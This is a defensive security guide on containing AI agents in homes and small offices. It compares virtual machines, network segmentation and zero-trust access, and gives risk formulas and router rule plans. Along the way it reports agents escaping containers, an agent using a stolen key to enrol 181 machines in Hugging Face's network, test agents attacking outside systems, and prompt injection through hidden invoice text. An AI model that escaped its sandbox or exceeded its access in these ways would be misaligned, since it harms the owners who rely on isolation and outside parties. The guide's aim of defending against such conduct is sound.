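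If the agent uses the bookkeeper's login, the policy engine can't give it less access than the bookkeeper has. Nobody can cut off the agent without also locking out the bookkeeper, and the logs will record the agent's actions as the bookkeeper's. Many of OpenAI's test containers shared one package-server login, so the login alone couldn't identify which agent was using it.

Rose and colleagues advise giving permissions to each subject individually, even when several have similar roles. They also warn that programs may face weaker authentication than people do. For example, a program might need only a key where an employee needs a password and a second factor.

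A separate identity also lets the office grant its agent permission for one task at a time. In the NIST design, access to one resource doesn't give access to another, and each grant should cover only what the task needs. The office could let its agent read the shared mailbox and enter draft invoices for half an hour each morning. An intruder who took over the agent at midnight couldn't do either until that half hour began.

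### Short-lived credentials

A stolen credential that expires after an hour is useless to an intruder who first tries it the next day. It protects much less against a fast intruder, since CrowdStrike reports an average breakout time of 29 minutes. An intruder who still controls the agent's computer can usually request a new credential when the old one expires, just as the agent does. Short lifetimes therefore help most after the owner has disconnected or cleaned the machine, when a copied long-lived key would still work from another computer.

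Tailscale (2026), which sells private-network software, describes a vault that stores a long-lived credential and issues temporary ones based on it. The owner enters the long-lived credential once, and the vault never gives it back. Tailscale warns that such vaults take a lot of work to set up and maintain, and that people tend to skip security measures that require work.

### A proxy that adds the credential

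Another option is to keep the bookkeeping token off the agent's machine. The agent sends its request to a proxy, which confirms that the request came from the agent, adds the token and forwards the request to the bookkeeping service. The reply returns through the proxy.

An intruder on the agent's computer then has no bookkeeping token to copy. The computer still needs a credential to identify itself to the proxy, but the office can make that credential useless anywhere else. Once the office disconnects the computer, the intruder also loses access to the books. If the proxy can tell types of request apart, it can also forward new invoices and refuse payment approvals.

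But while the intruder controls the agent, the proxy will also add the token to the intruder's requests. The proxy is a valuable target because it holds every credential the agent uses, so it should run on a separate machine that very few people can log in to. The office should also block requests for pages that display or create keys. Otherwise, the agent could get a new credential through the proxy and keep it.

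Tailscale sells a proxy of this kind, Border0, which it acquired in 2026. Most Tailscale customers haven't looked at it yet, so there is little experience of how well such proxies work in ordinary offices.

### The 136 keys at Hugging Face

Tailscale's software joins an organisation's machines into a private network, wherever they are, and controls which of them can connect to each other. Hugging Face used this software, and during the July 2026 intrusion, an agent that had already broken into one of Hugging Face's production machines read a store of 136 keys. One was a reusable key for joining the network, meant for machines that automatically test new code.

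The agent copied the key to computers outside Hugging Face and, over several days, used it to enrol 181 machines in the private network. Each received the same access as a genuine test machine. The key was valid and the network accepted any machine that presented it, so the agent exploited no flaw in Tailscale's product.

Tailscale's account discusses several settings that its customers can use. Their likely effects on this route differ:

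| Setting | Likely effect |
|---|---|
| Workload identity federation, in which the cloud provider vouches for each test machine | No enrolment key to steal, and outside machines can't join if the owner limits it to test machines |
| A key that works only once | At most one extra machine, instead of 181 |
| A key that expires quickly | No new machines after the expiry, but those already enrolled may remain |
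| Tailnet Lock, a separate approval for each new machine | Could refuse machines from unexpected addresses, if someone sets up that check |
| Narrower permissions for test machines | The machines could still join but would reach less |
| Keys tied to a chip in each computer | None, because the agent enrolled new machines and didn't copy an existing machine's identity |

Workload identity federation would have been the most complete fix for the private network, but it would not have protected the other 135 keys. Tailscale states that Border0, fully deployed, would have prevented the agent from reading any of the 136 keys. This is plausible because the proxy would have held them instead. But Tailscale has a commercial interest in the claim, and an agent in control of a production machine might still have sent requests through the proxy as that machine.

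Tailscale's criticism of itself is more persuasive, since the company has no commercial reason to exaggerate its own faults. It acknowledges that it had not made the safer settings obvious enough, and plans to turn them on by default where it can. An owner who buys such a product should therefore check its settings, starting with any reusable key that an agent's machine can read.

### Flaws in the products that do the checking

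In August 2025, two security testers from AmberWolf presented flaws in zero-trust products from Zscaler, Netskope and Check Point. *Zero Trust, Total Bust* (Cash and Warren, 2025) describes how they bypassed logins and device checks, gained extra privileges on computers running the products' client software, and set up malicious servers that could run code on computers that connected to them.

The most serious flaw was in how Zscaler handled logins. When a person signs in through a separate login service, that service sends Zscaler a digitally signed confirmation. FortiGuard's *Multiple ZTNA Products Authentication Bypass* explains that Zscaler didn't verify the signature properly, so an attacker could forge the confirmation. In the example office, an intruder could have posed as the bookkeeper, and the policy engine, working as designed, would have given the intruder the bookkeeper's permissions.

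Zscaler fixed the flaw on the day AmberWolf reported it, although it briefly returned several days later, according to Forrester's *Is Zero Trust Canceled?* Zscaler runs the service itself, so it could protect all its customers at once. Flaws that customers have to fix can last much longer. NetFoundry's *Lessons from DEF CON 33* reports that many organisations were still exposed to a Netskope flaw 16 months after its disclosure. NetFoundry is a competitor, but *Should you trust your zero trust?* (Barjole, Bertoli and Palhière, 2025) reports similar results from the researchers' own security tests, in which a flaw in Zscaler's device check could still be exploited at several organisations long after Zscaler had released a fix.

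Forrester argues that faulty products don't discredit zero trust, because the design is meant to combine several controls so that one failure doesn't become a catastrophe. Forrester coined the term and has a stake in the idea, but the argument is reasonable. It is less reassuring for a small office that relies on one product for everything. The same gateway or login check may protect the file server, accounting records and email, so one flaw can expose all three.

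Rose and colleagues note that an administrator's error in the policy engine's rules can disrupt an organisation's work, and that an outage of the engine could stop the whole organisation from functioning. AmberWolf's seven-month examination of three companies' products shows that such products can have serious flaws, but it doesn't give a failure rate for zero trust in general.

### Salesloft Drift and stolen tokens

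Intruders can also pass the check with a genuine token stolen from a supplier. The victim in Palo Alto Networks' Salesloft Drift case was one of many. CyberScoop's *Hundreds of Salesforce customers impacted by attack spree* describes Drift as an AI chat agent for sales. It quotes a Google analyst who knew of more than 700 potentially affected organisations, while Salesforce said a "small number of customers" were affected. The Google figure isn't a count of confirmed thefts, and Salesforce had an interest in playing down the damage.

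The intruders had access to Salesloft's development platform between March and June 2025 and stole the tokens that connected Drift to other services, according to McDermott's *Salesloft Drift supply chain attack leads to widespread data theft*. Another Google analyst told CyberScoop that one token stolen from Salesloft gave access to the tokens of every organisation linked to Drift. Customers had exposed their tokens only by connecting the tool.

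*Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reports that the thefts from Salesforce took place between 8 and 18 August. The intruders searched the copied records for passwords and cloud keys that might give them access to other systems. On 20 August, Salesloft and Salesforce cancelled all of Drift's tokens, which ended the attacks.

Expiry dates might not have ended the thief's access sooner. Services that use OAuth commonly issue an access token, which expires quickly, and a refresh token, which obtains the next access token. A thief with the refresh token can keep renewing access, so Salesloft and Salesforce had to cancel both kinds of token.

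Narrow permission did limit another part of the theft. The intruders used Drift tokens to read email in a very small number of Google Workspace accounts, but the tokens did not let them open colleagues' accounts, because each token covered only an account that someone had connected to Drift.

### How complete real deployments are

A gateway protects a server only if nobody can reach the server another way. If the office installs a gateway for its file server but leaves ordinary file sharing open to all 20 PCs, an intruder on any PC can connect to the server directly and skip the gateway's checks. The office can test for this by turning off the program that connects one PC to the gateway, then trying to open a shared folder from that PC.

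Rose and colleagues expected most organisations to run zero trust alongside older defences, and the available figures suggest many still do. GAO, the US Congress's audit office, compared the zero-trust plans of 22 civilian agencies with selected federal guidance. *Cybersecurity* (2026) found that almost all had plans, but only five had addressed all of the guidance by August 2026. Officials cited limited staff and money among their reasons.

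The headline of FedScoop's *Just 5 agencies have fully adopted federal zero-trust measures, GAO finds* (2026) overstates the audit, which assessed planning and didn't test whether intruders could get around the controls. Agencies were supposed to record how far zero trust had progressed on their most important systems. According to the article, 13 of the 22 had done so fully, six partly and three not at all.

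Surveys of companies look more encouraging, but they rely on managers' accounts of their own organisations. Gartner, a research firm, found that 63% of organisations had fully or partially implemented a zero-trust strategy. The survey, from late 2023, questioned 303 security leaders whose organisations had such a strategy or planned one, according to MSSP Alert. If the 63% refers to this group, the share among all organisations would be lower. Gartner also found that a strategy doesn't typically cover an organisation's whole environment.

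Controls for agents appear to be further behind. Route Fifty's *From Policy to Practice* reports that 11% of 275 federal IT and security leaders surveyed had fully integrated AI into their zero-trust design, and 13% enforced policy consistently across agents, devices and cloud services. *SailPoint warns of 40-to-1 gap in AI agent security* (Sugue, 2026) covers a SailPoint survey of 340 senior managers, in which 79% said their organisations ran agents in production, but only 2% had identity tools designed specifically for them. SailPoint sells such tools. An organisation without them may still manage its agents through ordinary accounts, so the 2% doesn't measure how many organisations have any control over their agents.

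### A hijacked agent with a valid identity

Even a complete, flawless deployment would accept some harmful requests. Suppose the office agent can update supplier records, including bank details. A criminal sends an invoice that appears to come from a regular supplier, with hidden instructions to replace the supplier's bank account number. The agent makes the change from its usual computer, with its own account and during its usual hours, so the request passes every check. The office's next payment to the supplier goes to the criminal.

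Rose and colleagues described both parts of this problem in 2020. In their example, an intruder who has a personnel officer's credentials and computer can open the employee database. They also warn that an attacker might trick a software agent into doing something the attacker has no permission to do. They were writing about agents that manage security systems, but the same risk applies to an agent that enters invoices.

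In zero-trust access, a policy engine compares each request with the requester's past behaviour. If the office agent normally opens 30 invoices a day and suddenly requests 3,000, the engine could refuse or ask for further proof of identity. That would limit the theft of files, but the engine would be much less likely to catch one changed bank account number among the day's ordinary edits. According to *What is Beyond Zero?* (Afifi-Sabet, 2026), some experts now worry that, because of AI, organisations need something more robust than zero trust.

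### What narrow permission and human approval cost

The office can reduce the harm by letting the agent enter draft invoices but not change bank details or send payments. Hidden text in an invoice could then cause a false entry, which someone could correct, but it couldn't move money by itself. This protection doesn't depend on recognising the attack. It is less convenient, because a person has to make every change to a supplier's bank details.

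Some restrictions create more work for people. An agent that isn't allowed to send email can't ask a supplier for a missing order number, so someone has to write the message or at least send the agent's draft.

If the agent needs a risky permission to be useful, the office can require a person to approve each use. The approval has to take place outside the agent. A mail service that required Summer Yue to approve deletions on her phone would have protected her inbox from her OpenClaw agent.

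A hijacked agent can tell the approver that a fraudulent change is a routine correction, so the approval screen should take the old and new account numbers directly from the bookkeeping service. Because the new account number may still look reasonable, the bookkeeper should call the supplier on a phone number the office already had. The one on the invoice may belong to the criminal.

If someone has to approve each of the agent's 200 daily actions, and each approval takes 15 seconds, they spend 50 minutes a day on approvals. Most people would probably start pressing the button without reading. If only five actions need approval, the total falls to 75 seconds, or a few minutes with a phone call, and the approver has a better chance of noticing something odd. But the other 195 actions then go ahead unreviewed, so the office has to choose them carefully. They could include reading an invoice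 or saving a draft, where a mistake is easy to correct.

Rose and colleagues list users' experience of zero trust as a subject that needs more research. They note that an organisation could cut a resource off from the network and allow access only from a directly connected terminal, but that in most cases this would be out of proportion and could stop work from getting done. An agent that needs approval for everything has a similar problem, because the bookkeeper might finish sooner by entering the invoices without it.

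## Comparing the failure rates of the three designs

Published failure rates don't show whether a virtual machine, a VLAN or zero-trust access fails least often. The rates range from a few in 100,000 to 100%. A failure rate is the number of failures divided by the number of chances to fail, and each source counted a different kind of chance.

| Published figure | One chance to fail | What the figure leaves out |
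|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's models broke into real systems in 6 of 141,006 runs | A test run in which internet access was possible | How many runs met the conditions for a break-in |
| AISI's agents acted against outsiders in 10 of 122 runs | A run of a difficult hacking exercise with open internet access | What agents do on ordinary tasks |
| GPT-5 escaped from containers in 50% of runs | A run with a weakness planted in the container | How many real containers have such a weakness |
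| Contestants broke out of VMs in 7 of 9 attempts | A prepared entry in a hacking contest | Teams that found no flaw and didn't enter |
| 11 of 11 Wi-Fi devices failed an isolation test | A product tested | How often an intruder is present to use the flaw |
| 81% of Dragos's assessments found poor segmentation | An industrial network assessed | Whether an intruder could have crossed |
| Stolen Drift tokens potentially affected more than 700 organisations | None given | How many organisations use similar tools safely |

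The failure rates of 100% for Wi-Fi devices and 50% for containers don't show that containers are the better barrier. A flaw in a router does no harm until an intruder on the Wi-Fi uses it, whereas a model was trying to escape in every run of the container test.

### Two rates worked through

Six runs in 141,006 is about 4 per 100,000. Four of the six came from one scenario, in which the fictional target shared its name with a real company's website. Without that coincidence, the rate might have been a third as high.

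Ten runs in 122 is 8%, roughly 1,900 times Anthropic's rate. With so few runs, chance could have changed the result considerably. The 95% interval, the range of true rates reasonably consistent with the result, is about 4.5% to 14%. Even that is too narrow, because it is calculated as if every run had the same chance of failure and no run affected another. But nine of the 10 runs used the same model, Mythos 5, and some agents reused accounts that an earlier agent had left for them.

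Both rates measure how often an agent with a hacking task and a route to the internet acted against real targets. Neither measures how often a barrier failed, because the internet connection was open in both cases, by mistake in Anthropic's tests and on purpose in AISI's. No agent escaped AISI's virtual machines in any of the 122 runs, but none tried to, so the runs did not test whether the machines could contain an agent that did.

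Neither rate is a good estimate of the risk in the example office, where the agent files invoices. If the agent did one run on each of 250 working days, Anthropic's rate would imply a 1% chance of an attack on outsiders over the year. At AISI's rate, an attack would be more likely than not by the ninth day. Anthropic also states that the safeguards on its public models would have blocked what its test models did.

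A result of no escapes is also hard to interpret without the number of attempts. The agent that escaped from QEMU did not escape from Firecracker, but it tried only once. An agent that escaped 95% of the time would still fail to escape in one attempt out of 20. If 100 attempts under the same conditions all failed, the true escape rate would probably be below about 3%.

### What gave way in each case

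The causes of past failures are more useful to an owner than these rates. In some cases, faulty software let through what it should have stopped. In others, the software worked but somebody had configured it wrongly. Sometimes a system accepted a valid credential from the wrong user, or an agent misused a service that its owner had permitted. The table gives a judgement on whether each design would have blocked the path.

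| Cause and case | Virtual machine | Network rules | Zero-trust access |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Broken software:** intruders used a toolkit for escaping VMs on ESXi | No, this barrier failed | No, an escape happens inside one server | Possibly, by refusing the intruders' administrator login earlier |
| **Broken software:** agents escaped a container at OpenAI through a kernel flaw | Yes, a VM has its own kernel | Not the escape, but perhaps the moves after it | Not the escape |
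| **Broken software:** Zscaler accepted forged login confirmations | No | Only for servers that the rules put out of reach | No, this barrier failed |
| **Wrong configuration:** test machines used by Anthropic had internet access | No | Yes, by blocking outbound connections | No, the targets belonged to other organisations |
| **Wrong configuration:** CISA's testers crossed from a web server to the internal network | No | Yes, with a stricter rule | Partly, by checking requests at each internal server |
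| **Valid credential:** an agent added 181 machines to Hugging Face's private network | No | Partly, by limiting what those machines could reach | Yes, if joining required proof of the machine's identity |
| **Valid credential:** thieves read Salesforce records with stolen Drift tokens | No | No | Partly, through narrower permissions |
| **Permitted service:** AISI's agents acted against outsiders over the internet | No, although the VMs held | Mostly, with a list of approved sites | No |
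| **Permitted service:** a trusted program on the host ran a command from a sandboxed agent's file | No, the agent never left its sandbox | No | No |

A virtual machine would have blocked only one of the nine paths, but that count understates the protection it offers, because intrusions that a VM contains rarely make the news. The column totals therefore don't measure how well each design works. None of the three designs would have stopped the last case, which depended on what the owner had shared with the sandbox.

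Some incidents have several causes. OpenAI's agents exploited a previously unknown flaw in a package server that they were permitted to use. Mythos 5's malicious package reached a security company through three successive weaknesses. The test machine had an open internet connection, the company's scanner apparently treated packages from the public registry as safe to install, and the scanner held credentials for other systems. Fixing any one of these three weaknesses would probably have kept the agent out of the company's wider systems, so an owner can start with whichever is easiest to fix.

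### A formula for the yearly risk

A simple model shows how the three designs work together:

P = q × [1 − (1 − h)(1 − n)(1 − c)]

P is the chance that, in a given year, the agent's machine turns hostile and something valuable is lost, and q is the chance that it turns hostile. Once the machine is hostile, h is the chance that it reaches something valuable through its host, n the chance that it does so over the network, and c the chance that it does so with a credential. A virtual machine lowers h, network rules lower n, and zero-trust access mainly lowers c by limiting what each credential can do.

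The chance that all three paths fail is (1 − h)(1 − n)(1 − c). The chance that at least one succeeds is 1 minus that product.

The numbers below are illustrative, and nobody has measured them for a home or small office. In this example, q, the yearly chance that the agent's machine turns hostile, is 0.10. With a VM alone, the yearly failure rate is 0.10 × [1 − 0.99 × 0.5 × 0.5], or about 7.5%.

| Set-up | h | n | c | Yearly risk |
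|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent runs directly on a computer with valuable files | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 10% |
| VM alone | 0.01 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 7.5% |
| VM and network rules | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.5 | 5.3% |
| VM, network rules and narrow credentials | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 1.1% |
| The same, with a VM ten times stronger | 0.001 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 1.0% |

If the risk is the same every year and independent of other years, a 7.5% annual risk means a 54% chance of at least one loss in ten years, and a 1.1% annual risk means a chance of about 10%.

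On these numbers, making the VM ten times stronger hardly changes the total risk, because an intruder would already be more likely to use the network or a credential. The owner still needs a VM, because without one h returns to 1 and the yearly risk to 10%, however good the other two barriers are.

The conclusion depends on h being small, which may be wrong for a capable agent that is trying to escape. If h were 0.3 instead of 0.01, the set-up with all three barriers would have a yearly risk of 3.7%, and a stronger VM would be the best improvement. When all three chances are small, the expression in square brackets is close to h + n + c, so the owner should usually try to reduce the largest.

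The value of c also depends on what the owner counts as valuable. If the home agent has full access to the family's mailbox, and the family would consider losing that mailbox serious, c is close to 1. The yearly risk is then about 10% whatever the family does about the VM and the network. Halving q, the chance that the machine turns hostile, halves the final risk in every row. One way to reduce q is to stop the agent from installing add-ons.

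### When one account opens everything

The formula assumes that the three paths are independent, which isn't true if one administrator account opens several of them. Suppose the office uses the same administrator name and password on the VM's host, the router and the file server, and an intruder on the agent's machine has a 20% chance of obtaining them. In that 20% of cases, every barrier gives way. In the other 80%, the earlier numbers still apply:

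0.10 × [0.20 + 0.80 × 0.1065] = 2.9%

With all three barriers in place, the chance that at least one path succeeds is 0.1065. The shared account raises the yearly risk from 1.1% to 2.9%. A VM ten times stronger would lower the risk only to 2.8%, while separate passwords would bring it back to 1.1%.

The size of the likely loss changes even more. All three paths would open in the same year about once in 400,000 years with independent barriers, but about once in 50 years with the shared account. P doesn't reflect this difference because it measures only whether an intruder reaches anything valuable, not how much.

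The shared account raises P because it makes each path more likely to open. Barriers that fail together don't always raise P. If h, n and c kept their values but the failures tended to fall in the same years, fewer years would have any loss, but those years would be worse.

### Attack tests with and without segmentation

Researchers would have to compare similar networks with and without a barrier to replace the illustrative numbers with real ones. Illumio, which sells segmentation software, paid the security-testing firm Bishop Fox to run a similar comparison in 2022. Two Bishop Fox consultants, one attacking and one defending, simulated a ransomware attack on four set-ups. The results appear in Illumio's *How Zero Trust Segmentation Stops Ransomware 4X Faster Than Detection and Response*.

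| Set-up | Result |
|---|---|
| Detection tools only | Every machine infected after 2 hours 28 minutes |
| Segmentation added once the defender noticed the attack | Attack stopped after 38 minutes |
| Ports that ransomware commonly uses blocked in advance | Attack stopped after 24 minutes, with two machines infected |
| Each application limited in advance to the connections it needs | Attack stopped within 10 minutes, with no spread |

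The order of the results makes sense and supports having rules in place before an attack. But the title's "4X faster" compares 10 minutes with 38, both from tests where the network had Illumio's software. Detection alone never stopped the attack, so there is no time to compare. The attack followed the same pattern each time, and a defender who has already faced it may respond faster in later rounds. The test shows that segmentation can contain an attack like this one, but not how often it would, because there was only one attacker and one defender, and the sponsor sells the product.

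Illumio (2020) presented a Bishop Fox test as a method that any organisation could repeat. Tests using it by people with no commercial interest in the results would be more useful than another sponsored test.

Akamai's *Segmentation Impact Study* (2025) is much larger but weaker as evidence. Akamai, which also sells segmentation products, commissioned the survey of 1,200 security and technology leaders. Companies using microsegmentation, which applies rules around individual applications or machines, reported containing ransomware 21.4% faster on average. But companies that use it tend to be large and are more likely to have a dedicated security team. These differences alone could explain the faster response.

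In the same survey, 81% of companies with microsegmentation were satisfied with their ability to limit an attack's spread, compared with 71% of those without it. The gaps for two other kinds of segmentation were similar, at about 12 points. All three may help by about the same amount, or well-run companies may tend both to buy all three and to be more satisfied in general.

### What insurance claims add

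Insurers and brokers can compare organisations that had costly incidents with those that didn't, which investigators of intrusions usually can't do. For Marsh McLennan's *Using data to prioritize cybersecurity investments*, published in 2023, the insurance broker matched organisations' answers to a security questionnaire with a year of claims and incident notices, from November 2020 to November 2021. For each security measure, it calculated a "signal strength":

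signal strength = chance of an incident without the measure ÷ chance with it

A value of 2 means that organisations without the measure had incidents twice as often. The study also gives the share of organisations using each measure and an overall incident rate of 9.6%. The incident rates in the last two columns follow from these figures if the overall rate applies to the organisations that answered the questionnaire.

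| Measure | Signal strength | Organisations using it | Implied rate with it | Implied rate without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hardening (tools that enforce secure settings on every system) | 5.58 | 96% | 8% | 45% |
| Managing administrator rights on PCs | 2.92 | 35% | 4% | 12% |
| Advanced protection software on PCs | 2.23 | 82% | 8% | 18% |
| Aiming to fix high-severity flaws within seven days | 2.19 | 24% | 5% | 11% |

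Marsh McLennan concludes that hardening reduces the likelihood of a successful attack by far the most, but that result depends on the 4% of organisations without it. In a group of 1,000, that would be 40 organisations with about 18 incidents, and organisations that lacked something so common probably lacked other protections too. Managing administrator rights could matter more in practice because 65% of organisations didn't do it. If the measures fully explained the differences, hardening in every organisation would lower the overall rate from 9.6% to about 8%, while managing administrator rights in every organisation would lower it to about 4%.

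The 5.58 may be inflated, because the study tested each measure separately, without adjusting for an organisation's size or its other protections. In the same tests, organisations that required a second login factor for administrators had slightly more incidents than those that didn't (a signal strength of 0.85). A second factor is unlikely to cause break-ins, so those organisations may have been more attractive targets, or the difference may be chance. Organisations that required a second factor in all three situations the study asked about did better, with a combined strength of 1.44.

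Segmentation's absence from the study's top ten measures isn't evidence against it. Marsh McLennan looked only at types of measure that it expected to affect how often incidents happen, and left out those that mainly affect how bad they are. Much of segmentation's benefit comes after an intruder is already inside, so this kind of study could easily miss it.

Later results are more modest. Marsh's *Incident response planning emerges as a key cybersecurity control* (2025) again ranks hardening first. Organisations that regularly practise their response to an attack were 13% less likely to have a serious incident, a signal strength of only about 1.15. The likelihood of a breach was 10% lower for each additional 25% of PCs that had detection software. If each step had the same proportional effect, organisations with the software on all their PCs would be about a third less likely to have a breach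 than those with it on none.

According to Help Net Security's *Cybersecurity signals* (2025), so many organisations now use a second login factor that having one no longer distinguishes them much, and the strength and coverage of the set-up matter more. Risk & Insurance's *Analysis Reveals Cybersecurity Controls That Reduce Breach Risk* (2025) also describes a sharp rise in the use of important measures. As fewer organisations go without a measure, researchers have fewer to compare with those that use it.

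In *Evidence-based cybersecurity policy* (2024), Woods and Seymour reviewed 18 studies linking security measures to real outcomes, including Marsh McLennan's. Reducing what attackers can reach and installing updates quickly were consistently the most effective measures. None was a randomised trial, in which measures are assigned by chance. Few studies examined protections inside a network, because researchers can scan a company's public servers without its help but can't see its internal rules. The lack of strong results for VLANs or virtual machines therefore reflects what researchers could measure.

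The review also shows how a security measure can look more effective than it is because careful companies are more likely to use it. Ransomware victims that used a second login factor paid the ransom in 69% of cases, compared with 81% of those that didn't. A second factor doesn't restore encrypted files, so companies that use one are probably better prepared in other ways, such as having working backups.

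Insurers' rules distort the data further. Pain and Romanosky (2026) explain in *Strengthening Cyber Resilience Through Insurance* that most insurers have limited knowledge of their clients' internal security and may refuse to cover those with poor protection. One insurer turned down an airport whose weaknesses included remote access without a second login factor. Poorly protected companies, which are the most useful for comparison, may therefore never appear in the claims. Applicants also have a reason to overstate their security if they expect their answers to affect the price.

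### Remote access and the 31% claim for zero trust

The largest differences in the claims data involve VPN devices, which let staff connect to an office network from outside. Zero-trust products often replace these devices. *Effectiveness of Security Controls* (Seymour and Woods, 2024) cites a finding by the insurer At-Bay that firms self-hosting either of two common VPN products were 11 times as likely to make a claim as firms with a cloud VPN or none. TechRadar's *Even the most complex and advanced business VPN tools* gives a later At-Bay figure of 6.8 times for ransomware among users of Cisco and Citrix products. At-Bay's *Performance of email security slips as email-related cyber incidents increase 30%* reports nearly four times the ransomware risk for on-premise VPNs in general.

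These multiples cover different products and outcomes, so they don't show that risk is falling. They suggest that a self-managed VPN device is a liability, partly because ransomware groups scan the internet for known flaws in such devices. But firms without a VPN may also have fewer staff, simpler systems or no remote access. Seymour and Woods add that once insurers identify a risky product, they may avoid customers who use it or require extra protection, which changes the next year's figures. Seymour works for Coalition, an insurer that competes on this kind of analysis.

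At-Bay (2026) reports that 73% of ransomware attacks on its customers in 2025 started with a VPN. That figure can't show how much a VPN adds to the risk unless we also know what share of all its customers had one. All these figures also concern how intruders get in. An agent's machine that turns hostile is already inside the network, so the figures can't be used to estimate n or c.

Zscaler's *How Much Cyber Loss Can Be Prevented By Using Zero Trust Solutions* (2025) makes a more direct claim for zero trust. Zscaler, which sells zero-trust products, commissioned Marsh McLennan to search descriptions of past incidents for keywords. Up to 31% described attacks that zero trust would be expected to prevent or limit, 23% described attacks it wouldn't, and the other 46% had too little detail to classify.

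The 31% is an upper limit, and the researchers didn't compare companies that had zero trust with companies that didn't. The study assumes that the design works as intended, which excludes flaws like the one that once let Zscaler's own product accept forged logins. The white paper applies the 31% to the world's estimated cyber losses to estimate possible savings of $465 billion a year. That calculation works only if the preventable incidents cost as much on average as the others.

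Marsh McLennan classed a negligible share of incidents at companies with revenue below $50 million as preventable by zero trust, so the example office, with its 20 PCs, shouldn't expect a 31% reduction. This doesn't show that small offices gain nothing, since the short descriptions of small companies' incidents may have contained fewer of the keywords.

A fairer test would run the same agent many times from the same foothold on two networks that differ in only one barrier. If the agent reached a protected file in half its runs on one network and a quarter on the other, about 60 runs on each would usually be enough to detect the difference. The fastest successful run on AISI's Zero Energy network cost about $50, and at that price all 120 runs would cost around $6,000.

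## Isolation plans for a home and an office

Until someone runs such a test, owners have to plan around the causes of past failures. The example home and office need different plans, mainly because the family's agent doesn't need to connect to the storage box, while the office agent has to connect to the file server.

### The home plan

The home agent saves bills and school letters that arrive by email. It doesn't need access to the family's mailbox or the storage box's password to do this.

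The agent runs on an old laptop that the family has wiped and that still receives updates. Microsoft accepts either a separate device or a dedicated VM, and advises treating either one as disposable. IMDA's *Responsible Deployment of OpenClaw* (2026) also suggests a rented server. A server would keep the agent off the home network entirely, but it has a monthly fee, and strangers can try to log in to it from anywhere. TechRadar's *How to safely experiment with OpenClaw* rates isolation as high for a VM or a Docker container but only medium for a separate small computer, because the computer holds real credentials. But a VM has the same problem if the family's passwords are in it, so the agent needs its own accounts wherever it runs.

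The family creates a new mailbox for the agent and sets their email service to forward it messages from the school, the electricity company and a few other senders. Password-reset messages and login codes stay in the family's mailbox, which the agent never signs in to. A criminal can forge a sender's address, so a hostile message may still get through. But an intruder who took over the agent would find only forwarded bills and letters in its mailbox.

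The agent hands files over by saving them in a cloud folder under its own account, and the storage box collects them every hour. The box should copy only new files. If it mirrored the folder, an intruder could delete the family's copies by emptying the folder. A harmful file can still reach the box this way, so the box should collect only PDFs and images.

The laptop goes on its own VLAN. The router applies these rules in order:

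| Order | From | To | Result | What the rule does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Agent's laptop | The router's address-lookup service | Allowed | Lets the laptop find websites |
| 2 | Agent's laptop | Anything else on the router | Refused | Keeps an intruder from changing these rules |
| 3 | Agent's laptop | Every device on the main network | Refused | Cuts the paths to the storage box, the work laptop and nine other devices |
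| 4 | Agent's laptop | The AI provider, the agent's mailbox, the cloud folder and update sites | Allowed | Lets the agent do its job |
| 5 | Agent's laptop | Every other internet address | Refused | Cuts the paths to a thief's server and to outside targets |
| 6 | Main network | Agent's laptop | Refused | Keeps an infected TV box away from the agent's control panel |
| 7 | Main network | The internet | Allowed | Lets the storage box collect the files |

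The parents open the control panel on the laptop itself, so rule 6 needs no exception.

Rules 4 and 5 are the hardest to set up, because they need a web proxy to work well. A family without one could allow all web traffic and accept that a hijacked agent might leak the forwarded bills. Another option is NemoClaw, NVIDIA's sandboxed version of OpenClaw, which intercepts requests to sites that aren't on an approved list and lets the owner approve additions. According to NVIDIA's *Which Open-Source Stack Adds Policy-Based Security Guardrails to an OpenClaw Assistant?* (2026), the list initially includes GitHub, Telegram and ClawHub, the public registry of OpenClaw skills. The family should remove all three, because its agent doesn't need them and data could leak through GitHub or Telegram. NemoClaw runs on the agent's own machine, so it is a weaker barrier than a rule on the router.

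### With only a basic router

Guest Wi-Fi can replace rules 3 and 6 if the router properly enforces the guest network's isolation, but many routers don't. It takes about ten minutes to set up and works with the cloud folder.

A second cheap router gives stronger separation. The family plugs it into the first router and moves all their own devices to the new one, leaving only the agent's laptop on the first. The second router's firewall then blocks uninvited connections from the laptop, just as it would block them from the internet. Putting the agent behind the second router instead would not work, because routers normally let connections out, so the laptop could still reach the family's devices.

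The laptop can still open the first router's settings page, so that router needs a strong password that nobody saves on the laptop. Some games and video calls also work less well through two routers.

A family that can't change the network can give the agent its own accounts and remove the storage box's password from the machine the agent runs on. On Windows laptops, they can also mark the home Wi-Fi as a public network, which makes Windows block most connections from other devices.

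### The office plan

The office creates an identity that only the agent uses. The agent can read the shared mailbox, save files in the invoice folder and enter draft invoices, but it can't change bank details or approve payments.

Windows file servers often check logins with the office's login server. The router would then have to let the agent's computer connect to that server, which is the most valuable machine in the building. The office can usually avoid this by creating the agent's account on the file server itself.

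For cloud services, the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026) recommends credentials that expire when the job is complete. Some bookkeeping services offer only a long-lived key. In that case, the office keeps the key on a proxy that adds it to the agent's requests.

No administrator signs in to the agent's computer with an account that works anywhere else. When something breaks, the office wipes the computer and reinstalls its software, which takes longer than a quick repair but leaves no administrator credentials behind.

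The computer has its own network segment, and the proxy and a small log store are on another. These rules apply in order:

| Order | From | To | Result | What the rule does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Agent's computer | File server, for file sharing only | Allowed | Lets the agent save invoices |
| 2 | Agent's computer | Proxy | Allowed | Carries all web requests |
| 3 | Agent's computer | Log store, to add entries only | Allowed | Keeps a record that an intruder can't erase |
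| 4 | Agent's computer | Everything else | Refused | Cuts the paths to the 20 PCs, the login server, the router's settings and the open internet |
| 5 | PCs and servers | Agent's computer | Refused | Keeps an intruder on a PC away from the agent's credentials |
| 6 | Proxy | Email, bookkeeping, AI provider and update sites | Allowed | Lets approved requests through |
| 7 | Proxy | Everything else | Refused | Cuts the indirect path through the proxy |

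Without rule 7, the proxy could be a machine that the agent is allowed to reach and that has a way out, like OpenAI's package server in July. Rule 1 leaves a path that the office can't close, so the file server needs prompt updates and its own administrator password.

Staff may also want to run agents on their own PCs. Microsoft's *Windows platform security for AI agents* (2026) announced an early preview of process isolation, which limits the files and network connections available to code that an agent runs. It works inside the user's Windows session, so it is a weaker barrier than a separate computer and does not replace this plan.

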